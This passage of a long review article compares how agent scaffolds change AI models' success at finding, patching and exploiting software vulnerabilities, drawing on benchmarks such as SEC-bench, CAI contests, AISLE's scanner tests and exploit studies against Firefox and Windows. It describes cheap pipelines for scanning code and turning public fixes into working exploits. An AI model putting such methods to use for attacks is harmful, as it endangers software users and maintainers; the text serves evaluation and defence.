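| Patch, o3-mini | 17.5 | 12.5 | 31.2 |

Moving from Aider to SWE-agent raised the success rate for patching by 14 or 15 percentage points for every model, and for proofs of concept by 4 to 11 points. It also removed a larger share of the failures in patching, about 17% for each model, compared with 4% to 11% for proofs of concept. Proofs of concept rose more in relative terms. Claude produced ten times as many with SWE-agent and o3-mini eight times as many, while neither model doubled its patches. However, each of these two models had produced only one proof of concept with Aider,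 so a second would have halved its ratio.

Chance could account for a good part of these differences. When Lee and colleagues repeated the SWE-agent runs with o3-mini five times, the success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9%. They take this as a sign that their results are stable. But if the deviation is in percentage points, two identical runs would typically differ by about nine points, more than half of the patching uplift. All three models improved by nearly the same amount, which makes the improvement less likely to be due to chance. The difference between the two uplifts is less certain, especially for Claude, where it comes to two tasks.

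With Claude, SWE-agent also cost about seven times as much as Aider per proof of concept (an average of $1.52 against $0.21), but only about three times as much per patch ($1.29 against $0.44). Some of the uplift in proofs of concept may therefore come from longer runs. With o3-mini, SWE-agent produced more patches than Aider at a slightly lower cost, so extra spending can't explain that improvement.

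Part of the patching uplift had little to do with security. About 62% of OpenHands's failed patches were in the wrong format, often because repeated edits had made them enormous. For one flaw, OpenHands changed about 7,000 lines, while Aider and SWE-agent changed fewer than ten. Aider never made a formatting error, because it records its changes with the version-control program Git, but it more often submitted no patch. A scaffold that reliably submits a small, valid patch has an advantage on this benchmark even if it doesn't help the model understand the flaw. On the proof-of-concept task, Lee and colleagues attribute some failures to long build logs that buried the useful information and to agents that didn't use a debugger.

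The scoring may also overstate how well agents patch. *CyberGym-E2E* points out that SEC-bench doesn't test whether the patched program still works. A patch passes if the program compiles and the crash no longer happens, even if the agent has disabled a feature that users need.

SEC-bench comes closest of the three benchmarks to testing small models, because it includes o3-mini. OpenAI has not published that model's size, but in SWE-agent it patched nearly as many flaws as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (31.2% against 33.8%) at a tenth of the cost. Switching from Aider to SWE-agent helped o3-mini about as much as Claude in patching and slightly less in proofs of concept, so the cheaper model showed no sign of gaining more from a better scaffold.

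Lee and colleagues also compared a single agent with the team of specialised agents they had used to build the benchmark. In a test on 50 vulnerabilities, the team's success rate was 35.6% at reproducing the crash and 81.2% at producing a fix, against 33.3% and 58.3% for the single agent. The larger difference in fixing may not show that the team helps only defence, because each stage received only the cases that had passed the stage before. The overall success rates imply that the team fixed 13 of 16 flaws and the single agent 7 of 12. The fixing agent could also often assemble its patch from the maintainers' own published changes, which is much easier than writing one.

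### Agents that attack and defend at the same time

In a live contest, an attacker and a defender work on the same machine with the same time limit. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches on Hack The Box, a security training platform. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had to defend their own while breaking into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4 in CAI, an open-source scaffold from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work.

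Out of 46 team entries, 25 (54.3%) patched at least one vulnerability and 13 (28.3%) gained initial access to the other team's machine, a statistically significant difference. The defenders' lead disappeared when Balassone and colleagues applied stricter criteria for a successful defence. Only 23.9% patched a flaw and kept their services fully available, and only 15.2% did both and also kept the attackers out. Defending agents often broke a service by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

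Every agent used the same scaffold, so these figures measure how well the agents performed, not how much scaffolding helped them. Attackers and defenders also started from unequal positions. The defenders had root access (full administrative control) to their own machine, while the attackers had only a network address and 15 minutes to get in. More than half the matches were draws, usually because neither team had captured anything.

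The scaffold probably also affected the success rates. This version of CAI had trouble with a common networking tool that the attackers needed, so the researchers had to steer agents towards alternatives. They also had to redirect agents that lost focus. A later version fixed the tool problem and could have raised the attackers' success rate with the same model.

The stricter comparisons can't establish near-parity between attack and defence, though Balassone and colleagues interpret them that way. For patching with full availability, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14-point lead for the defenders to a 22-point lead for the attackers. The strictest definition also depends on the opponent, since a team could meet it partly because the other side's agent never found a way in. The choice of definition matters for measuring uplift, because a scaffold could improve raw patching but leave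 successful defence unchanged if its extra patches also took services offline.

A later paper from the same company, also called *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), did vary the scaffold. It added a guidance layer that maps possible attack routes, ranks them using game theory and passes a summary to the agent. With the company's own model, alias1, the agent completed one attack exercise in 2 of 15 runs without guidance and 6 of 14 with it. If guidance made no difference, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The paper's headline rise from 20.0% to 42.9% compares two versions of the guidance, not the guided agent with the unguided one.

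The same paper tested guidance in contests. On one machine, teams whose attacking and defending agents shared the guidance won 52.4% of matches against unguided teams, which won 28.6%. A match score combines points for attack with points for keeping services running, so the win rates can't be compared with the success rate in the attack exercise to tell whether guidance helped attack or defence more.

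Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, also credit the scaffold with a large effect. CAI scored over 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent in their contests. But CAI ran alias1, Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex ran GPT-5-Codex, so each scaffold used a different model. The comparison also uses CAI's best scores from four match-ups, but the other agents' scores from only one each.

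### The missing comparisons

Newer benchmarks have done little to fill the gap. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to SEC-bench, has 344 harder vulnerabilities in browser engines and the Linux kernel, but it requires only proofs of concept and runs each model in a single scaffold. GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks with Codex, and the open-weight GLM-5 solved 4% (13 of 344) with OpenCode. These results don't show how much closer GLM-5 would come to GPT-5.5 with a better scaffold.

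EVMbench, which OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec released in February 2026, tests both attack and defence by having models detect, patch and exploit flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. With one exception, however, it ran each model only in its own developer's scaffold. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) ran three models in a second scaffold, the open-source OpenCode, but only on detection. Models scored 1.7 to 5.0 points higher in OpenCode than in their developers' scaffolds in five of six comparisons. Peng, Wu and Zhou left out patching because EVMbench's results suggested that the main difficulty was finding the flaw. GPT-5.2 patched 90.2% of the flaws when it received a hint about which mechanism was broken.

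Peng and colleagues varied two other kinds of elicitation on both detection and exploitation. With custom tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate rose from 35.0% to 37.5%, but its exploitation score fell from 32.0% to 20.8%. When GPT-5.2's reasoning effort was raised from the lowest to the highest setting, its detection rate rose from 24.2% to 28.3%, but its exploitation score fell from 37.5% to 29.2%. These differences may be due to chance, since the exploitation set has only 24 vulnerabilities and most configurations ran once. They are still a reason not to assume that whatever improves detection will also improve exploitation.

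The table below collects the paired results from the three benchmarks. Figures are percentages, and arrows run from the weaker or simpler scaffold to the other one. Only the first two rows involve working exploits, and both date from May 2025. No row covers an open-weight model or a model known to be small, so the table has no evidence on the models that worry people most.

| Source and model | What varied | Attack or shared task | Patching | Which gained more |
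|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CRFM, o3-high | Custom shell agent → Codex CLI, with different limits and more refusals | Exploit: 37.5 → 47.5 | 35.0 → 90.0 | Patching, on every measure |
| Stanford CRFM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom shell agent → Claude Code, with different limits and no thinking mode | Exploit: 67.5 → 57.5 | 60.0 → 87.5 | Patching, on every measure |
| Lee and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Aider → SWE-agent, with higher spending | Proof of concept: 1.2 → 12.5 | 20.0 → 33.8 | Patching in points, by a margin within chance; proof of concept by ratio |
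| Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o | Aider → SWE-agent, with higher spending | Proof of concept: 0.0 → 3.8 | 11.2 → 26.2 | Patching in points; no ratio possible from zero |
| Lee and colleagues, o3-mini | Aider → SWE-agent, with higher spending on proofs of concept only | Proof of concept: 1.2 → 10.0 | 17.5 → 31.2 | Patching in points; proof of concept by ratio |
| Lee and colleagues, benchmark construction | One agent → several specialised agents | Proof of concept: 33.3 → 35.6 | 58.3 → 81.2 | Patching, but from only 12 and 16 cases |
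| *CyberGym-E2E*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenHands → Claude Code, under the same $10 cap | Crash found: 9.3 → 18.1 | 68.9 → 77.4 | Equal in points; discovery by ratio; patching by share of failures removed |

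## Finding vulnerabilities and rejecting false alarms

Finding vulnerabilities is the step that attackers and defenders share. A scaffold can make up for what a small model lacks here by choosing which code the model examines, adding context from elsewhere in the program, running code to test suspected vulnerabilities, and filtering out false alarms.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that does all four. The internet company started with about 450 lines of instructions for a single session, but one run found only about half the bugs that several runs found together. In the full system, some agents first map the program and work out who might attack it. Others each look for one class of flaw, and the scaffold keeps them below a quarter of the context window because models start to invent details when given too much text. These agents can also compile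 and crash small pieces of the program, which improved quality the most. A separate agent then tries to disprove every finding. Cloudflare uses frontier models, so its results don't show whether the same scaffolding would be enough for a small model.

### Small models given the right code

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access only to selected organisations and publicised several old flaws that the model had found in widely used software. AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and patching vulnerabilities, tested whether much smaller models could recognise two of these flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, reports the results and argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

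One of the flaws was a 17-year-old buffer overflow (a failure to check that incoming data fits the space set aside for it) in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. Each model received the faulty function with a short explanation of where its data came from, and had to answer in one go without tools. All eight models found the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, is an open-weight model with 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

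Results varied much more on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system, even though the prompt contained a hint. Only GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, identified the whole problem, and Kimi K2 identified part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

A reader, Chase Brower, then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when given the corrected FreeBSD function. On 9 April, Fort added a test of six models, with three runs on each version of the function. All six found the flaw in the original in every run. Only GPT-OSS-120b also recognised the corrected version as safe in every run. Qwen3 32B did so in two runs, Codestral in one, and GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 in none.

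Sensitivity is the share of flawed code that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of sound code that it leaves alone. In these runs, sensitivity was 100% (18 out of 18) and specificity was 33% (6 out of 18). Perfect sensitivity means little by itself, since a model that called all code vulnerable would also have it. AISLE's models did better than such a model because they described the actual flaw, but Fort acknowledges that the prompt probably nudged them towards finding something.

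The most common mistake on the corrected code was to argue that the length of the data could be negative and so bypass the new check. The length variable can't hold a negative number, but its definition is in a different file. A scaffold that looked up the definition might have prevented some of these false alarms.

A model's specificity on one piece of code also does little to predict its specificity on another. Fort had tested more than 25 models on a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b, which never recognised the corrected FreeBSD function as safe, got this one right. GPT-OSS-120b got it wrong, as did most of the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. However, Fort first ran this test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 now passes it.

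Larger tests have found the same weakness, even in scaffolds with several agents. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) reports that MultiVer, a multi-agent detector, caught 82 of 100 flawed samples but flagged 86 of 102 corrected ones. The system in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) caught all 132 flawed samples from a synthetic test set, but its false-alarm rate for one class of flaw was 90%. Its agent for checking findings let false alarms through because the corrected code looked much like the flawed version. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), models reasoned correctly about both the flawed and corrected versions of the same code in fewer than 30% of responses.

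### Finding the right code

AISLE's models didn't have to search, because Fort had already picked out the function. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much that helped. Semgrep, which makes code scanners, gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. This is closer to what Anthropic asked of Mythos Preview, which started from whole files but could also run the program to test its ideas. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus each had eight attempts per flaw.

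On the FreeBSD file, only 2 of the 40 attempts, both by GPT-5.4, named the right function as the main finding. Opus 4.6 reached it in seven attempts, but only after settling on a different supposed flaw. Qwen 3.6-plus made the only successful attempt on the OpenBSD file. When Semgrep supplied just the function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the FreeBSD flaw every time, though never with a complete explanation. When given only the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6-plus usually identified most of the cause, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it in all eight attempts. Narrowing the input helped far more than switching between these models.

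Semgrep objects that AISLE's prompts came close to describing the flaws, and that rediscovering a known flaw means little without a count of the false alarms that came with it. The objection about prompts applies more to OpenBSD than to FreeBSD, where three models in Semgrep's own test found the flaw when given only the function. Vidoc Security, another security company, had more success than Semgrep. Its *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports at least partial results on flaws in five projects, including OpenBSD and FreeBSD.

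Fort concedes that results on isolated functions are an upper limit on how well the models would do in a full scan. But he argues that a good scaffold isolates functions for the model, as Anthropic's does. If he is right, a small model's usefulness depends on whether its user has a scaffold that can find the right function. That scaffold would also pass the model thousands of functions without vulnerabilities, so specificity would matter much more than it did in AISLE's first test.

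In *System Over Model*, Fort tests the reply with nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that AISLE has published. It goes through every file rather than choosing where to look. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws with the briefing as context, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times, using text searches of the codebase to check its assumptions. The scanner supplies context and filtering, but it can't run code.

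Fort ran six models on the FreeBSD file, three times with the flaw and three times with the correction. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the corrected file only once. Three of them had also taken part in the test on the isolated function:

| Model | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: correction recognised | Scanner, whole file: flaw found | Scanner, whole file: flaw not reported after correction |
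|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

With the scanner, these models raised one false alarm instead of four in nine runs, but they missed the flaw three times, which they had never done before. This may be partly because they had to read a 1,653-line file instead of one function. The drop in false alarms may also be smaller than it looks, because a run on the corrected file counted as right if it didn't report this particular flaw, whatever else it flagged.

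Results for GPT-5.4 allow a rough comparison between the scanner and Semgrep's test. The model found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs with the scanner but in only two of eight attempts with Semgrep's plain request, and it reported something else in the other six. The samples are small, and the scanner's prompts contain examples of common memory errors in C. Still, the results suggest that even a basic scaffold can make up for much of the performance the model loses when nobody isolates the vulnerable function.

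Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours. Hundreds of reports passed the filtering, and Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants. Some were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests together cost less than $100. This is good evidence that a cheap model in a simple scaffold can find new bugs in important software. But Fort doesn't say how many of the reviewed reports were real bugs, so readers can't calculate how often the scanner was right.

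When Fort tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it reliably detected only a handful. He also does not list the subtler OpenBSD flaw among its finds. Provos, who added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, did get a scaffold to identify that flaw, though he knew in advance which code to give it. According to his *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the flaw by reading the code, but confirming it required the larger Opus 4.6 and some manual steering.

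AISLE's later benchmark, *HoF-Bench* (2026), covers more flaws. It tests whether a minimal scanner, given the right files, can rediscover 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's AI system had found. The best of ten small or cheap models found 65 of them, and the flaws that every model missed were mostly in C code. Because an AI system had already found all 95, they are probably easier for such models than vulnerabilities in general.

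Searching code thoroughly can sometimes make up for using a weaker model. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by Eddie Zhang on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a network administration tool. Frontier models found the flaw inconsistently, and an autonomous agent failed to find it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A local model found it every time in a simple scaffold that went through the code file by file.

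### Which models gain most from the help

In Galea Curmi and Wilde's comparison, a small open-weight model gained far more than GPT-5.5 did from a better prompt and a map of the code. Similarly, in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* (May 2026), Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder targets and that a better scaffold closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout, even though it has the same base model as GLM-5. Iozzo therefore concludes that later training matters more than architecture.

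Iozzo's result is about open-weight models and doesn't necessarily extend to small ones. GLM-5.1's successor has roughly 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. With GLM-5.1, Provos's scaffold found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library, but a much smaller model, distilled from a larger one, couldn't run the workflow at all. A small model may be unable to follow a scaffold with many steps. Nano-analyzer avoids this problem by requiring very little of the model at each step. Even so, Fort had to write extensive code to interpret GPT-5.4-nano's answers, because the model couldn't reliably follow a required format.

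Three other tests contradict the idea that weaker models always gain most:

- Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested models on missing access checks, which let one user see another's data. Semgrep's own scaffold lists the places where outsiders can send requests and points the model at them.
- Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, used 15 repaired flaws in a web application to compare the scaffold of their company, Hacktron, with general coding tools.
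- Nohl, in *Beyond Fable*, split one long set of review instructions into several smaller tasks and counted the findings on a financial web application.

Semgrep scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real) with recall (another name for sensitivity). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so a detector scores low if either is very low.

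| Test and measure | Model | Simpler set-up | Richer set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, F1 | GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% |
| Semgrep, F1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 53% |
| Pedhapati and colleagues, flaws found, weighted by severity | GPT-5.5 | 49% | 89% |
| Pedhapati and colleagues, flaws found, weighted by severity | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 46% |
| Nohl, number of findings | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 43 |
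| Nohl, number of findings | GLM-5 | 28 | 54 |
| Nohl, number of findings | Gemma4-26b, 3.8 billion active parameters | 12 | 17 |

GPT-5.5 improved a lot in two of these tests, though it had gained almost nothing in Galea Curmi and Wilde's. Its low starting scores probably explain some of the improvement, but a low starting score doesn't always lead to a large gain. Opus 4.8 started lower than GPT-5.5 in Hacktron's test and barely improved. Pedhapati and colleagues suggest that its safeguards may have interfered or that it may have rejected its own correct findings.

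Nohl's small model gained the least in both absolute and relative terms. However, he counted unverified findings, so some of the larger gains could be false alarms. The two company tests didn't measure uplift for open-weight models, because neither included one in both set-ups. Pedhapati and colleagues found that all the open-weight models missed one critical flaw even with the scaffold, and only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught it.

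*The Agent Is Not the Scanner* found that weaker models tended to gain more from added security instructions. It tested 11 models on 20 short pieces of code, with and without the instructions, three times each. The correlation between a model's baseline F1 and its gain in F1 was −0.81. The four weakest models gained 0.066 on average, and the weakest of all rose from 0.477 to 0.593. Models that started at 0.75 or above lost 0.038 and raised slightly more false alarms. Six models improved and five got worse.

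The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The 11 entries come from only six models, some of them tested at several reasoning settings, so they aren't independent. A model that did badly by chance in its baseline runs would tend to improve in the next ones, which produces some negative correlation even if the instructions have no effect. It is reasonable to conclude that strong models don't need a checklist and may do worse with one, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

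The same author found that adding tools lowered the average F1 from 0.659 to 0.610, in a single run per model. The code samples couldn't run, so the tools had nothing to act on and only took up space in the model's input. The author found the same tools essential in live hacking exercises. Designers can also misjudge which tools will help. Cloudflare connected a conventional code scanner to its system, but the agents never used it in a month of runs.

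These gains may also be shrinking. In August 2026, PentesterLab reported that Winfunc had used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six vulnerabilities in NGINX, a widely used web server, and that the scaffold seemed to matter much less than it had a few months earlier. Earlier versions had needed detailed instructions on how to search.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions and 10 of them are flawed. A detector with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity finds all 10 but also flags 10% of the 9,990 sound functions, producing 999 false alarms. Only about 1% of its 1,009 reports are true.

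| Sound functions wrongly flagged | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 1% |
| 1% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 50% |

Flaws are rare, so the false-alarm rate largely determines whether the reports are usable. *Recall Without Discrimination* defends MultiVer's many false alarms on the grounds that a missed flaw can lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes an engineer's time. But if each report takes ten minutes to dismiss, 999 false ones take four weeks of full-time work. At MultiVer's measured rates, the 10,000 functions would produce about 8 true reports and 8,400 false ones. Its false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary code, because it was measured on corrected functions, which look unusually similar to flawed ones.

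*System Over Model, Tested* ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw, using small open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 157 suspected defects and kept 30 after filtering. A manual review of all 30 found only one real defect, and it wasn't the known flaw. With GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner detected the known flaw but dropped it after its rounds of review gave conflicting results.

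When the author repeated the runs, the missed detections mostly disappeared. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of that file, and GPT-OSS-20b's review kept it in 11 of 14. The false alarms remained until the author added a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the reported flaw. This cut Gemma's reports from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. The new stage also kept the known flaw in all five trials in which the author supplied that report separately. Gemma's five remaining reports still needed checking by hand, and the author doesn't say whether the one real defect was among them.

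The new stage addresses a common cause of false alarms. According to *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), models often overlook code that makes data safe before it reaches the suspicious line, or misread the order in which the program's code runs. In one case, the supposed flaw required two functions that could never be part of the same version of the program.

Even a well-funded system leaves a lot of work for people. Cloudflare's scanner had produced 20,799 candidates by June 2026, of which 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another scanner brought the total to 13,841. After Cloudflare removed duplicate, misdirected and low-risk reports, its engineers had 7,245 left to act on. The company doesn't claim to know how many flaws it misses, because nobody has a complete list to compare against.

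Cloudflare can decide how much to filter its own scanner's findings, whereas open-source maintainers receive reports from anyone and have to read them all, because any of them could describe a real vulnerability. Fort blames a flood of false reports for the end of the bug bounty at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Hadrian's *Does your programme see what attackers see?* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures because they couldn't sort through them fast enough.

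An attacker can try each candidate on a private copy of the software, discard the failures and stop at the first one that works. False alarms still use the attacker's computing time, but nobody else has to read them. Fort was similarly selective in reviewing the FreeBSD scan, taking the best 30 to 40 reports and leaving hundreds unread. That is enough for someone who needs a few real bugs, but it leaves FreeBSD's maintainers with any real flaws described in the unread reports, which someone else could find.

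A scaffold that rejects false alarms is therefore most useful to the people who must read all the reports, while one that only finds more candidates can add to their backlog. Defenders can also ask for proof, and Provos argues that they need a working demonstration of each flaw because reports based only on reading code waste so much of their time. But stricter proof requirements exclude more real flaws. Semgrep notes that a filter that keeps only findings with a working exploit will discard vulnerabilities the model couldn't exploit. Attackers have little use for those vulnerabilities, but defenders who discard them leave them unrepaired.

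## Turning vulnerabilities into exploits

An attacker who has found a flaw still has to turn it into an attack that works. Much of the early evidence on whether scaffolds help with this comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or file to recover a hidden string called the flag. In the Princeton-led study *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how far an attacker could improve an agent on these puzzles with a small budget and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in an existing capture-the-flag scaffold.

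The researchers tried five kinds of improvement. The two simplest are allowing more attempts at each puzzle and more steps within each attempt. The model can also rewrite its own prompt after a failure, train on its successful attempts at practice puzzles, or revise the scaffold's workflow, which covers how the agent plans and uses its tools.

With a budget of eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, success on the InterCode CTF benchmark rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The test set had only 36 puzzles, all from a contest for secondary-school students, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on real software. But it shows that testing an agent only as supplied can miss a gain that almost any attacker could afford. More attempts and more steps also helped on two other contest benchmarks, although each further increase added less.

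### Revising the scaffold after a failure

When more attempts stop helping, a different scaffold might still help. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that starts with a minimal scaffold adapted from Mini-SWE-Agent. After a failed attempt, the model diagnoses what went wrong and revises the scaffold for that target. The system keeps several versions of the scaffold and drops the less promising ones, with at most 16 attempts per target. Fan and colleagues compared this system with 16 independent attempts in the original scaffold.

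The four models tested are open-weight, but all are too large to run on an ordinary laptop. Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters. The agents attempted 200 contest puzzles, 33 simulated break-ins and 40 real vulnerabilities, and they tried the real vulnerabilities both with and without a description of the flaw. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with the fixed scaffold (before the arrow) and the revised one (after it).

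| Model | Contest puzzles | Simulated break-ins | Real flaws, no description | Real flaws, with description | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3 → 35.5 | 51.5 → 60.6 | 15.0 → 25.0 | 27.5 → 32.5 | 9.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 39.6 → 54.7 | 60.6 → 72.7 | 20.0 → 37.5 | 37.5 → 45.0 | 13.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4 → 32.9 | 42.4 → 66.7 | 17.5 → 27.5 | 30.0 → 40.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.3 → 29.2 | 24.3 → 63.6 | 15.0 → 32.5 | 27.5 → 32.5 | 17.7 |

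The average gain over all 16 comparisons was 13.6 points. Increasing the number of attempts from 4 to 16 with the fixed scaffold had added only 1.4 points, so the revised scaffolds solved tasks that more attempts probably wouldn't have.

Qwen3-235B had the lowest starting scores and the largest average gain, but its lead comes entirely from the simulated break-ins, where it solved 13 more of the 33 tasks. Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of the four models, gained the most on the other three sets of tasks, so the results only partly support the idea that weaker models benefit most.

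The comparison gives CyberEvolver and the fixed scaffold the same number of attempts, but CyberEvolver makes extra model calls to diagnose failures and rewrite its scaffold. CyberEvolver also beat six agents that people designed for these benchmarks, though those agents had only four attempts per task. CyberEvolver's extra attempts probably account for only a small part of that lead, since the fixed scaffold improved little after its fourth attempt.

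All of these tasks are offensive. Fan and colleagues left vulnerability discovery for future work and did not test patching, so nobody knows whether the method would also add 13.6 points for a defender. They argue that the method suits attacks better than programming, because a break-in either works or doesn't, while a patch that passes its tests still needs careful review. This suggests that defenders would gain less, though feedback after a failure also helped agents find and patch flaws on CyberGym-E2E.

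### Strong models with simple tools

Models have since become much better at writing exploits. The security company Forescout found in 2026 that half of the models it tested could produce working exploits on their own. A year earlier, 93% had failed at exploit development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. Some developers now train models directly for these skills. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking...* (2026). Models trained this way may need less scaffolding.

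GLM-5.3 is a large open-weight model, with 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave this model very little scaffolding and a difficult target, the Firefox browser.

The experiment relied on the patch gap. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's public source code before it ships the version that contains them. In the meantime, anyone can read a fix and work out what was wrong, while users still have the flawed version. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla tries to limit this by describing security fixes as ordinary improvements, but GLM-5.3 recognised which changes mattered.

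The model received the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and any information public on the day that version was released. It was first told to look for unreleased fixes, then worked without further help. It had to produce a web page that, as soon as it loaded, read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. It succeeded for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12 hours.

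The $1,000 covers only the attack. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, which included running preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker might need less preparation, but would probably need some. The low price therefore applies to someone who already has a working set-up and wants to attack the next release.

To attack the most recent versions, the model needed a separate, unpublished flaw in addition to the public fixes. KIberblick reports that the model rediscovered this flaw in every attempt. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

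The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such attacks, because better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

### The same tools with different models

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) kept the scaffold simple and varied the model. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that many systems still have. The Anthropic researchers gave several Claude models of undisclosed size a command line and a text editor, but no internet access. The public models ran with their safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

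One test used 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages. In three attempts per fix, Claude Mythos Preview crashed the unrepaired program in 14 cases and built working exploits in 8. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed it in 11 cases and built exploits in 2. The other test used 21 vulnerabilities in Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview produced 18 crashes and 8 exploits that gave an ordinary account full control of the machine. Opus 4.8 produced 15 crashes and no exploits.

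Opus 4.8 was thus fairly close to the stronger model at showing that a flaw was real, but far behind at exploiting it. Proof-of-concept benchmarks such as SEC-bench are therefore a poor guide to how well a model can exploit flaws, and probably to how much a scaffold helps it do so. A scaffold could produce many more crashes without giving an attacker many more working attacks.

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. On Firefox, Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The median time between a fix becoming public and its release was 19 days. By comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

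The patch gap also continues after release. Microsoft publishes most Windows fixes and their updates on the same day, but organisations then take time to install them. Even with Windows Autopatch, a managed update service that Xiao and colleagues consider relatively fast, a fix typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled devices. Defenders who save time by installing only the fixes that seem most urgent may leave exploitable vulnerabilities unpatched. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 vulnerabilities as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those and a full exploit for one.

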